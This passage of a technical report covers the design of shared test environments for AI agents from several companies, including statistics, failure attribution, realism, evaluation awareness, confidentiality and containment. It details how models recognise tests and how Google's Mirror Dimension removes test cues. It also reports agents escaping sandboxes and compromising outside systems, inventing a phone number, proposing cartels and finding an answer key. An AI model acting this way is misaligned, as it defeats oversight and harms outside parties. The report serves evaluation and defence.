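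### How many runs to do

Suppose the seller's agent oversells in 10 of 100 independent runs. The estimated failure rate, p, is 10%, and with n runs the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 runs, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. If an update halved the rate from 10% to 5%, the operator would need roughly 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

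Evaluators also have to vary the runs. A hundred runs of one negotiation measure the failure rate in that negotiation, which may be a poor guide to the rate in negotiations with different prices and deadlines. Running 100 different negotiations once each is usually better than running 10 negotiations 10 times each.

Even fairly large tests can fail to separate good agents from slightly better ones. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could repair 62 failed runs by changing a single action. It continued each run five times after the change, but the margins of error were still about 10 points either way. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. An operator with similar margins should not publish a ranking of its participants.

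### Orbit

Running a scenario hundreds of times, changing one setting at a time, requires suitable software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for evaluating language models, with ready-made components for tool use, long conversations and grading. Orbit, which is still at an early stage, extends Inspect to long runs with many independent agents and no central controller. A configuration file sets which agents can communicate, when they act, which models they use and what memory they share. Experimenters can then rerun the same scenario with a different communication network or model.

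Orbit's first version includes coding, desktop, browser, customer-service and resource-sharing tasks. It can add four kinds of threat: hidden instructions, a compromised agent, collusion and misuse. Its defences include monitors and guardian agents. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used Orbit to turn three single-agent misuse benchmarks into tests of multi-agent systems, then varied the agents' roles, connections and memory across six models.

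The agents in Orbit run independently, but one experimenter normally configures them all. An operator could use Orbit for the simulated world and the repeat runs. For four rival companies, the operator would probably have to add signed records and a way for each company to connect an agent from its own computers.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

When a run fails, the participants will want to know whose agent caused it. The best-known test of this is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. For each run, annotators marked the agent responsible and its decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The original results for finding the exact step were 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two subsets, as cited by Naagarajan and Streif (2026) in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

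Later methods do better. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model specifically for the task, and it beat much larger general-purpose models. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to recognise decisive errors from a language model's internal activity as the model reads the run.

| Exact step found | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original Who&When results | 25.5% | 8.8% |
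| *AgenTracer* | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step in a run used earlier ones, then traces errors through the map. On all 184 runs in Who&When, its best version found the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model, given only the whole run to read, found the agent in 62.5% and the step in 17.9%. The improvement is large, but an operator using the better method would still blame the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time. The agents in Who&When also work together on one task, whereas each agent in a market has a reason to write messages that make a failure look like someone else's fault.

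High scores on other benchmarks can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Many of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while success was still possible. For these failures, the annotation marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. In their own set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

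Artificial errors in benchmarks can also be easy to recognise from their wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found this in *Who&When Pro*, a successor with 12,326 failed runs, which was built by replaying the successful start of a run and then inserting a mistake. In one of the benchmark's systems, a simple word classifier that read each step separately identified the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, did so in 58.8%. On a different benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier was more accurate than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors (66% against 48%) but less accurate on natural ones (20% against 55%). An operator that plans to use an automatic investigator should therefore test it on failures that agents produced themselves.

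People don't always agree on whom to blame either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against treating attribution as a task with one correct label, and offers a benchmark that accepts several expert perspectives. Blame also depends on the definition used. If one agent makes an error that another was responsible for catching, Chen and colleagues blame the agent that should have caught it, whereas the Who&When definition points to the original mistake. Suppose the carrier's agent gives a wrong delivery date and A's agent, which had agreed to confirm all dates, doesn't check it. The carrier's agent is at fault under the Who&When definition, but A's agent is at fault under Chen and colleagues' definition. The participants should agree on a definition before the test, when none of them knows which one will favour its own agent.

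Restarting from a snapshot gives stronger evidence than reading the record. Canale and Soulis restored each failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replaced one action, and let the same agent continue. They then did the same with the original action left in place, and calculated

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, an agent had sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation. It succeeded in 5 of 5 continuations with a corrected email and in 1 of 5 when it sent the original again, an improvement of 80 percentage points. The comparison matters because agents often recover by luck. When runs were restarted at a random step with nothing changed, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best model's corrections achieved an average causal repair of 51.3 points.

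The operator could apply this test to the overselling dispute by replacing the seller's promise with "only 40 units are left". If B then found the other 30 units elsewhere in 9 of 10 continuations, compared with 1 of 10 after the original promise, the promise clearly affected the outcome. But the operator might get the same improvement by having B's agent check the stock before relying on the promise. The experiment can identify changes that would have prevented the failure, but the participants' agreement has to determine who should have made them. Where the tests can't isolate one cause, the operator should follow *CARE*, which allows findings of "multiple causes" and "unknown".

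## How closely the environment must resemble deployment

An operator can estimate how often the seller's agent oversells in the simulated market by repeating a run. Whether the agent would oversell as often in real trade depends on how closely the simulation matches that trade in the features that affect overselling. Nobody can copy every feature of a real market, and making the wrong features more realistic can make a test worse. An operator therefore has to decide what a test is for before choosing how accurate each part must be.

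### Fidelity, detail and validity

Fidelity is how closely one feature of the environment matches the same feature in deployment, so calling a whole market "high-fidelity" means little. The simulated order tool might accept and refuse exactly the same orders as the seller's real system and still look nothing like it on screen. That difference matters for an agent that works from screenshots, but not for one that only makes tool calls.

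Adding detail can even reduce fidelity. Operation Blended Warrior, an annual event that linked simulators from the US military and industry, introduced a dense model of downtown Seattle in 2017. *Operation Blended Warrior 2017 Terrain Database Interoperability Lessons Learned* (Woodman, Kehr and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Marines' laptops could handle normal training but not this terrain. Some systems crashed, and aiming and firing lagged behind the mouse, which made using a weapon less realistic.

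A conclusion from a test is valid if it also holds in deployment. Even an exact copy of the market could lead to a false conclusion if the operator measured the wrong thing, for example by treating on-time delivery as evidence of honesty. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses "construct validity" for whether a test measures the intended property and "ecological validity" for whether its setting approximates deployment.

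The mix of situations matters too. Suppose the seller's agent oversells in 2% of ordinary orders and 30% of orders placed during a shortage. If half the test orders come during shortages, the agent oversells in 16% of them. If shortages affect only 5% of real orders, the rate in deployment is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

Even if every simulated order were perfectly realistic, the overall figure would still be nearly five times too high. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch the representativeness gap. An operator can correct for it by reweighting the results, as in the calculation above, but only if it has tested every situation and knows how common each one is.

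Some conclusions require a much less realistic environment than others. The Vending-Bench Arena, a crude simulation of retail, was enough to show that models will propose cartels, but not how often they would do so in real commerce.

### Setting fidelity feature by feature

If the operator of the made-up market wants to know how often agents break promises when stock runs short, it might set these requirements:

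| Feature | Fidelity needed | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | High for what they accept, refuse and report, including errors; low for appearance | Send the same calls to the real and simulated tools and compare the replies |
| Prices | Realistic size and frequency of changes; the prices themselves can be fictional | Compare the changes with several months of the companies' price history |
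| Delays | Close enough that offers lapse and information goes out of date about as often as in real trade | Halve and double the delays and see whether the results change |
| Data | High for faults such as missing fields and contradictory dates; low for names and addresses | Ask sales staff to pick out the simulated records from a mixed batch |
| Length of run | Long enough for a broken promise to affect later dealings | Extend some runs and see whether the failure rate keeps changing |
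| Number of agents | Enough buyers to compete for the stock | Add buyers until the failure rate stops changing |

The table would be different for another purpose. To study how fast a price war spreads, the operator would need accurate delays and many more sellers, but could leave out the contradictory dates. To test whether agents resist commands hidden in product listings, the operator would need realistic listings but only one buyer.

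Checks that vary one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Longer delays might be harmless with two buyers but harmful with ten, because ten buyers change the stock more often. Testing every combination of low and high settings for all six features would take 2⁶ = 64 versions of the market, so an operator would probably test only the combinations it has reason to suspect.

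Qi and colleagues criticise benchmarks for offering clean tools and stable interfaces, when real systems are noisy, slow and only partly visible. This fault is common in simulations because an order tool that always works is easier to write. In a shared market, such a tool would remove many of the situations in which agents could misunderstand each other. For example, if the real order system sometimes times out after accepting an order, agents will disagree about whether a sale took place, and a test with a perfect tool would not show how they handle the disagreement.

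### The fair-fight problem

Linking simulations from different owners can also reward inaccuracy. Suppose buyers A and B each connect their own warehouse simulator. B's includes the loading dock's opening hours and the queue of trucks, while A's accepts deliveries at any time. The carrier's agent finds that deliveries to A never fail, so it offers A lower rates. This makes A's agent look like the better negotiator, although in deployment A's dock would close at night too. Because B loses by having the more accurate simulator, every participant has a reason to leave out its own constraints.

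Engineers who link military simulators call this the fair-fight problem. Under the US Department of Defense definition that Woodman and colleagues quote, a fight is fair if differences between the simulations affect the outcome significantly less than the participants' actions and resources do. In one of their examples, a river exists in only one simulator and blocks a unit there, while a unit in another simulator could cross the same spot freely. A tank might also drive through a house that its own simulator doesn't contain.

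In 2016, several organisations in Operation Blended Warrior processed and distributed terrain data separately, and some of the resulting versions were inconsistent. The US Army set up a single repository for 2017 to prevent this, but some participants still built their own terrain from other source data. The programs that drew the terrain also differed in how many objects they displayed and how quickly they refreshed the screen. Woodman and colleagues note that a purely visual flaw doesn't necessarily make a fight unfair. A building that floats slightly above the ground may be harmless, but a wall that only one side can see gives the other side a clear shot. They list the faults they saw but do not measure how many engagements each one changed.

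They recommend comparing the simulations side by side early on and working out what each system needs. The event's organisers had been unable to do either properly. Richbourg describes a program that searches linked environments for conditions known to cause such anomalies, so that organisers can design scenarios that avoid those conditions. Another remedy is to calculate disputed results in one place. Military engineers have proposed a shared server that works out every weapon's effect, because the weapon models in individual simulators vary so much. The market's operator could similarly apply one set of delivery rules to both buyers' docks.

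The operator can also measure unfairness directly. It could have a scripted buyer place 200 identical orders through A's simulator, then the same 200 through B's. If 98% arrive on time through A's and 85% through B's, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the buyer can't have caused it because the same program placed both sets of orders.

A fair environment can still have low fidelity. If both docks accepted deliveries all night, neither buyer would have an advantage, but the carrier would learn nothing about missed delivery slots. The operator should also keep advantages that exist in deployment. If A staffs its dock around the clock, its simulator should reflect that.

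### Agents that recognise a test

A realistic market may still produce misleading results if agents can tell that it is a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asking up to five questions about each, such as whether a user or an evaluator would receive the output. A transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test.

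Li and colleagues then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues had found results of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different transcripts, so comparing their figures doesn't show a trend, but within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model Li and colleagues tested always had the highest result.

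These results come from asking models whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly, which nobody has established. Other researchers count how often a model mentions the test unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. *The Evaluation Differential* gives a figure of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation in 2026. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that awareness fell between Sonnet 4.5 and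 Opus 4.7.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, explaining that the model often said it was being tested and probably recognised the test even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

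The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more in some cases, though it remained at least as well behaved overall as earlier Claude models. Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a web research test, and found the answer key. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score therefore gives reason to doubt a good safety result, but doesn't show that the result is wrong.

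Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is being tested, so part of the improvement could come from behaving more cautiously when it thinks it is being observed. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers this suspicion an obstacle to predicting how the models will behave in real use.

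In a shared environment, one agent can make the others suspect a test, for example if the carrier's agent writes to them that the market looks like a simulation. The operator should search messages for such remarks and report the runs that contain them separately. It could also tell the agents in half the runs that they are in a test. If the seller's agent oversells in 4% of the runs where it was told and 10% of the others, its behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the agents might have guessed they were in a test even when they weren't told.

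For some purposes, the operator can tell the agents that they are being tested. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, when they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They reasoned that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. But they also told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and it later gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking the researchers for one. They suspect that their instructions encouraged this. Disclosure is a poor choice for a test of honesty, because an agent that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual.

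### Google's imitation of the web

Google's Chrome team built Mirror Dimension to test the agent behind Chrome's auto browse feature, which visits websites and fills in forms for users. The environment contains thousands of simulated websites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites (*Mirror Dimension for Agents*, Google, November 2026). The team used simulated sites because the live web changes constantly and an agent could do real harm there. Most of the engineering went into removing cues that showed the agent it was being tested.

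The web address was the most obvious sign that the environment was a test. If the team had hosted all the sites under one test domain, the agent would have seen an address containing words such as "fake-sandbox-sites". Instructing the agent to visit such an address also made it suspicious. In Mirror Dimension, the agent goes to a site's real address, but the sandbox intercepts the request before it reaches the internet and passes it to a local proxy, which returns an imitation of the site.

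This created another cue, because browsers are designed to detect interception. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and Chrome shows a warning if it doesn't trust the issuer. So the proxy creates a certificate for each site as needed, and the team sets up the sandboxed browser in advance to trust the certificates it issues.

Agents also noticed sites that seemed static or half-finished, so the imitations respond to clicks and remember what visitors do. To build each site, a person describes the tasks to test, then one AI agent writes a specification, another builds the site, and others use it to look for faults. The last cue came from tests of whether agents obey hidden commands that engineers plant in pages. Engineers at first selected each attack through an extra term in the page's address, but Mediasat reports that models often noticed the term and realised they were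 in a test. The sandbox now sends the choice of attack in a part of the request that doesn't appear in the address.

Each repair removed a cue that someone had discovered, and others may remain. The style of the AI-written text may be one. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript of real use seemed depended on which model had written it, and that every judge found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. If one model writes all the sites, or all the emails in a simulated market, its style could become a cue. Anthropic has tried basing scenarios on real internal transcripts instead, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Participants in a shared market could supply old negotiations with the names and prices changed.

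Mirror Dimension shows that one company can build a convincing environment on a large scale. Its pipeline lets each engineer generate more than 1,000 attack variants a day, compared with a few dozen by hand. But Google controls the agent, the browser and every site, so there are fewer problems to solve than in a shared market. In a market of four organisations, any participant's connection could introduce a cue that the operator had removed elsewhere.

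### Scale, live data and long runs

The Cooperative AI Foundation has five criteria for testbeds. They should be scalable to a realistic number of agents with varied tools, and faithful to how frontier agents behave. They should be externally valid, meaning researchers can specify the deployment conditions under which their conclusions do and don't hold. They should also be safe enough for studying dangerous collective behaviour, and reproducible enough for comparing methods. An operator with a limited budget has to trade some of these criteria against others.

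Frontier agents are expensive, so operators have to trade scale against fidelity. At $100 per agent per run, roughly what Andon Labs paid for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol, $40,000 buys 100 runs with four agents or one run with 400. The four-agent runs would give a usable estimate of how often the seller oversells, but they would miss effects of size, such as the fall in customers' utility that *Magentic Marketplace* found when agents could choose among many businesses. A compromise is to surround four frontier agents with 396 small models at $1 each. At $796 a run, the same budget would cover 50 runs. The operator would have to check that the small models don't distort the results, for instance by replacing a few of them with frontier models in some runs.

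Freezing the data keeps results comparable over time, but they become less relevant as the data ages. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a test on the live internet isn't comparable with the same test a year later, because agents can find more information. Sandboxes avoid that problem but lose some construct validity. In a market, frozen data can also make an agent appear to forecast well. If the operator replays last year's steel prices, a newer model may remember them from its training. The operator could freeze the data for each round of testing, replace it every few months, and link the rounds by running an unchanged agent on both sets of data. If that agent completes 80% of its orders on the old data and 72% on the new, the new data is probably harder, and the operator shouldn't blame the other participants' agents for a similar drop.

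Long runs expose failures that short ones miss. The agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested took about 45 minutes to build its app and submit it, then waited ten days for Apple's decision. Building and submitting the app cost $25, but checking on the review cost about $975. During the wait, the agent forgot where to find its login details. It also cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without prompting, partly by handing the checks to subagents. An hour-long test would have recorded a success at low cost, and a simulation that skipped the wait would also have missed most of the cost.

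Few people can afford to repeat long runs, and one success is weak evidence of reliability. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and use their method to find out what agents can do rather than to rank them. For a shared market, the operator could run a few simulated months in full, save the market's state and the agents' memories at several points, and start many short runs from each saved point. This would show how agents with a history behave, although all the short runs would inherit the peculiarities of a few long ones.

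### Whether sandbox results predict deployment

There is little direct evidence on how closely the environment must resemble deployment when agents come from several organisations, because the shared sandboxes that could supply it are only starting to appear. Evidence from single agents suggests that benchmarks can err in both directions. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate ability because developers can train models on any task precise enough to grade automatically, and because test questions leak into training data. Benchmarks can also understate ability, since an agent may fail over an obstacle that a person could clear in seconds. Their own agent needed five manual interventions, four because of Apple's rules or software faults and one because the agent forgot login details. An automatic test might have marked the whole run as a failure.

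Improvements made in a sandbox can carry over from one model to another. Qi and colleagues studied one agent's failures in 24 scenarios and designed changes that cut its violation rate from 16.7% to 4.2%, or from four scenarios to one. When they applied the same changes to 13 systems in 100 scenarios, all 13 improved. But both sets of scenarios were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes would work in deployment.

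To find out how well the sandbox predicts real trading, an operator would have to record the sandbox's predictions, let the same agents trade for real, and compare the results. Suppose the sandbox predicts that A's agent will make a costly mistake in 4% of orders and B's in 2%, and the real figures are 9% and 5%. The sandbox ranked the agents correctly, which helps a company choose between them, but a company that relied on its figures to budget for losses would have set aside less than half of what it needed.

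Rare failures are harder to check, because an agent that oversells once in 1,000 orders will probably handle its first 200 real orders without overselling.

Companies will also tend to deploy only the agents that did well in the sandbox. If those agents all have similar scores, the scores may seem unrelated to performance in deployment, even if the sandbox was good at screening out weak agents. The operator could reduce this by letting some of the weaker agents trade too, in small quantities and with a person approving each order.

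## Access, confidentiality and containment

Companies will enter their real agents in a shared market only if they can protect their secrets, but the operator needs to know which agent it is testing. The easiest way to check is to inspect the agent's internals, which could expose those secrets. How a company connects its agent determines how much each side has to take on trust and how much damage the agent could do outside the test.

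### Three ways to enter an agent

The seller can keep its agent on its own computers and give the operator a remote endpoint, a network address where the agent receives observations and returns actions. The operator never sees the model, instructions or memory. The seller sees everything the operator sends the agent, including the test tasks. In NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Application Teams*, the US standards agency asked outside teams for this kind of access to their AI applications. It required sessions with a resettable starting state and responses generated without human involvement. (The pilot's name has nothing to do with the UK agency ARIA.)

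A remote endpoint lets the seller submit the same service it uses at work, running on the same computers. Distance adds some latency, but usually much less than the model does. The greater difficulty is that the seller could change its agent partway through the test. To detect this, the operator could send the same 100 messages at the start and the end. If the agent asks for a deposit in 70 replies the first time and 40 the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This check would miss a change that affects only rare situations.

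Human help is also hard to rule out. The operator could open 200 sessions at once without warning, more than a sales team could secretly handle, but staff could still step in on the few that mattered most.

Alternatively, the seller can hand over a container, a package that holds the agent's software and everything it needs to run. The operator runs every container on the same hardware and records its hash, so the seller can't swap versions or have a human stand in for the agent. But the operator could then read and copy the seller's instructions and code. The agent's memory may also contain other customers' data, which the seller may have no right to share. Wiping the memory would remove that data, but the test would then miss any behaviour the agent had learned in deployment.

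Many companies can't put their model in a container because they rent it from a provider. The container then has to call the provider over the internet, so the operator must allow at least one outside connection. The provider sees the agent's prompts and can update the model during the test without changing the container's hash.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. To enter an agent this way, the seller encrypts it and sends it to the operator. The enclave starts a small loading program that both sides have inspected, and the chip signs a statement containing that program's hash, a step called attestation. The seller checks the statement and sends the decryption key to the loading program, which unlocks the agent and runs it. The program can report the agent's hash to the operator in every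 session without revealing the agent. If it releases only the agent's actions, it also hides the test tasks from the seller.

ARIA's *Programme Thesis* (2026) describes secure hardware as practical today, but with weaker guarantees than advanced cryptography, which remains impractical for many uses. Researchers have broken the protection of some hardware enclaves, in some cases with physical access to the machine, so the operator should rent enclaves from a cloud company instead of keeping the machines itself. An enclave can't protect prompts that the agent sends to a model outside it. Because the operator can't search the agent for malicious code, it has to restrict what the agent can reach.

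| | Remote endpoint | Container | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the model, instructions and memory | The owner | The owner and the operator | The owner before the run; nobody during it |
| Who sees the test data | The operator and the owner | The operator, unless it shares the data | The operator, unless it shares the data |
| Latency | Network delay, plus the speed of the owner's computers | The same hardware for everyone | As for a container, plus some time for encryption |
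| Version control | Weak | Strong for everything in the container | Strong for everything in the enclave |
| Main ways to cheat | The owner swaps agents, adds human help or saves the tasks | The operator copies the agent, or the agent attacks the host | Someone attacks the hardware, or the agent attacks the host |

For the made-up market, remote endpoints are probably the best default. The four companies mainly want to know how their deployed services behave together, so they have little reason to enter an agent other than the one they deploy. If the operator publishes a ranking or awards a prize, they have more reason to cheat, and a container or enclave becomes worth the extra work.

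### The Scaling Trust Arena

The fullest public design for a shared environment is the Arena, part of the £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme run by the UK agency ARIA. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (March 2026) invited bids to build and run it, with a budget of about £10 million over three years.

The Arena would host benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark scores one agent, or part of one, without live interaction, and anyone can download it and run it locally. In a challenge, several agents interact live. Each receives a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on leaking certain data, and reports its completed task at the end. In one proposed challenge, agents earn points for finding what their private data has in common, but lose points if any agent learns more than that. Two buyers might similarly want to know which suppliers they share without revealing the others.

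Most teams would enter agents that try to complete their tasks while following their policies. Red teams would enter agents whose only goal is to make another agent break its policies. ARIA also planned to enter a baseline agent and a baseline red team. If every entrant faced that red team, no agent could look secure just because it had faced weak attackers.

ARIA proposed separate scores for utility (completing tasks) and security (respecting policies), because an agent could avoid leaks by never interacting, but it would be useless. Suppose agent X completes 80% of its tasks and respects its policies in 60% of sessions, while for agent Y the figures are 50% and 95%. On a weighted average, X scores higher if utility counts for more than about 54% of the total. A company can look at both scores and choose the agent that suits its risks. But ARIA planned to award £250,000 in prizes each quarter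 and £1 million each season, so it will need a rule for combining the scores. It had not settled the exact method, and also planned to measure cost and performance across different challenges.

ARIA decided not to require a single communication protocol or agent framework. The Arena would not host agents, although ARIA might offer credits for outside hosting. Many teams would therefore probably connect through remote endpoints. ARIA also did not promise fairness across hardware or computing budgets, so a richer team could gain an advantage from faster computers unless a challenge rewarded cheaper infrastructure.

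The request lists four threats to the platform itself: agents that break out of the sandbox, theft of other participants' strategies or code, attacks that overload the servers, and Sybil attacks on the leaderboard, in which one person enters under many names. For example, someone could enter 20 weak agents that all give in to a favoured one. Identity checks would make such attacks harder but would also discourage some entrants, and ARIA wants teams with a wide range of skills from anywhere in the world to take part.

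ARIA would choose the challenges and govern the programme, while its partner built and ran the platform. A Safety Oversight Committee would give independent opinions on matters such as rule changes, vulnerability disclosure, and challenges that might lead agents to develop dangerous capabilities. ARIA's February thesis had proposed a board from academia, industry and civil society to adjudicate rule changes, which sounds like a stronger role.

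The plan has changed considerably since March, when ARIA intended to launch a digital Arena in October 2026 and add physical elements later. An autonomous business was then only one of several example challenges. ARIA now plans a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines, and sell real products and services. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects to open it in early 2027. It has released an initial specification and is collecting feedback on Discord. The scoring and prize plans described here date from March, so they may change too.

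Real sales will make the Arena more realistic, but the operator can't undo them or return the whole economy to its starting state, as it could in a sandbox.

The Arena's openness may also deter companies. ARIA wants everyone to have access eventually to the results, including transcripts, and plans to ask contestants to open-source their work after competing. A research team might accept that for a chance at £1 million, but the seller in the made-up market would be unlikely to publish the agent that negotiates its prices. The Arena will probably produce more evidence about which security methods survive attack than about how particular companies' deployed agents behave together.

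### What the safety institutes learned

Governments have already worked together to test agents, but they did not place the agents in a shared environment. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a network, founded in November 2024, of government bodies from ten countries and regions. All members except the United States took part in the network's third joint exercise, which included the cybersecurity tests mentioned at the start of this report.

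Singapore led the other half of the exercise, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools to test for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Seah and colleagues report that agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English. The best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks. The models and topics also differed, so tool use may not explain the whole gap.

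Seah and colleagues counted a task as failed if the agent caused harm, refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not use its tools. A single pass rate therefore does not distinguish unsafe agents from unhelpful ones, but ARIA's separate scores would.

Much of what the institutes learned was about the tests themselves. Their two judge models disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were too lenient in most languages. In the cybersecurity half, agents encountered faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but barely changed the other's. The institutes recommend quickly testing the settings for each model and checking that every task is possible.

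They also suggest considering whether to exclude tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of faults in the environment. Excluding a task is harder in a shared market. If a fault stops the carrier's agent from confirming deliveries, it also affects the seller and both buyers, so the operator may have to discard the whole run.

If an agent in the institutes' exercise sent money, a simulated tool returned a result, but no other organisation's agent received the money or replied. The institutes could therefore see that an agent had leaked a password, but not how another company's agent would use it.

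### What participants must agree on

The institutes had no agents of their own to defend. Companies do, so they should agree on the rules before the first run.

The participating companies need to decide who will see the results. If participants can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will be misleading. Suppose four agents fail in 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of runs. Their average failure rate is 9%, but if the two worst withdraw, the published average falls to 3%. The companies should therefore commit in advance to publishing the results, even if they publish only totals without names. ARIA's thesis proposed making material open by default after 60 days, with embargoes for vulnerabilities so that developers have time to fix them.

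Each company should also be able to challenge the test set-up before the results are published. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks with external tools.

The use of rivals' transcripts needs its own rule. A could use its conversations with the seller to improve its simulated seller, but also to train its agent to exploit the seller's habits. Repeated sessions make such exploitation easier. Suppose A knows that the seller's minimum price is between $6 and $10, and that the seller's agent accepts any offer at or above that minimum. By offering the midpoint of the remaining range each time, A can find the minimum to within a cent in nine sessions. The operator can prevent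 this by assigning the seller a different, fictional minimum in each session. But A will still learn how the seller's agent bargains, and a ban on using that knowledge would be hard to enforce.

Competition law is a particular concern for A and B because they buy the same goods. In many legal systems, rivals can break the law by exchanging sensitive information about prices or plans, even if they don't agree to fix a price. Using fictional prices reduces this risk, as does having the operator keep each buyer's transcripts from the other. Before the test, the companies should get legal advice. They should also decide what to do if their agents form a cartel during it, because a company that saw its agent collude and deployed it unchanged could hardly claim later that it hadn't expected the behaviour.

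Finally, the agreement should allocate liability. A reasonable starting point is for each participant to pay for damage its agent causes, and for the operator to pay if its containment fails. The agreement should also set out how to split the cost when nobody can tell what went wrong. In its request for proposals, ARIA was open to shared liability or a safe harbour that would protect its partner from some legal risks, such as malicious code that others run within a challenge's intended scope. It warned that this might not always be possible. The agreement generally can't remove the rights of an outsider whose systems an agent damages.

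### Containment and incident response

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. OpenAI gave a statement to ITPro for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

Connecting several organisations adds to this risk because they may misunderstand who is responsible for each connection. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that, by Anthropic's account, neither company knew until additional monitoring revealed it. A shared market has more connections, which increases the risk. If each participant's connection has an independent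 2% chance of being left open, the chance that at least one is open is about 8% with four participants and 33% with 20.

A remote endpoint creates another risk because the agent runs outside the operator's sandbox. Its orders in the market are fictional, but it may have access to its owner's real email and bank accounts. If the seller's agent sends a quotation with a hidden command, A's agent might carry out the command using those accounts, and the test would have let one company's agent cause harm inside another company. A should enter a copy of its agent with dummy accounts and no access to A's real systems, even though the copy will differ slightly from the deployed agent.

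The operator should block outside connections by default, except those that agents need to reach their models. Before each session, it should confirm that the blocks work by running a script from every place where an agent can connect. Telling agents that the world is simulated does not contain them. It could even lead them to treat real systems as part of the test if a connection turns out to be open.

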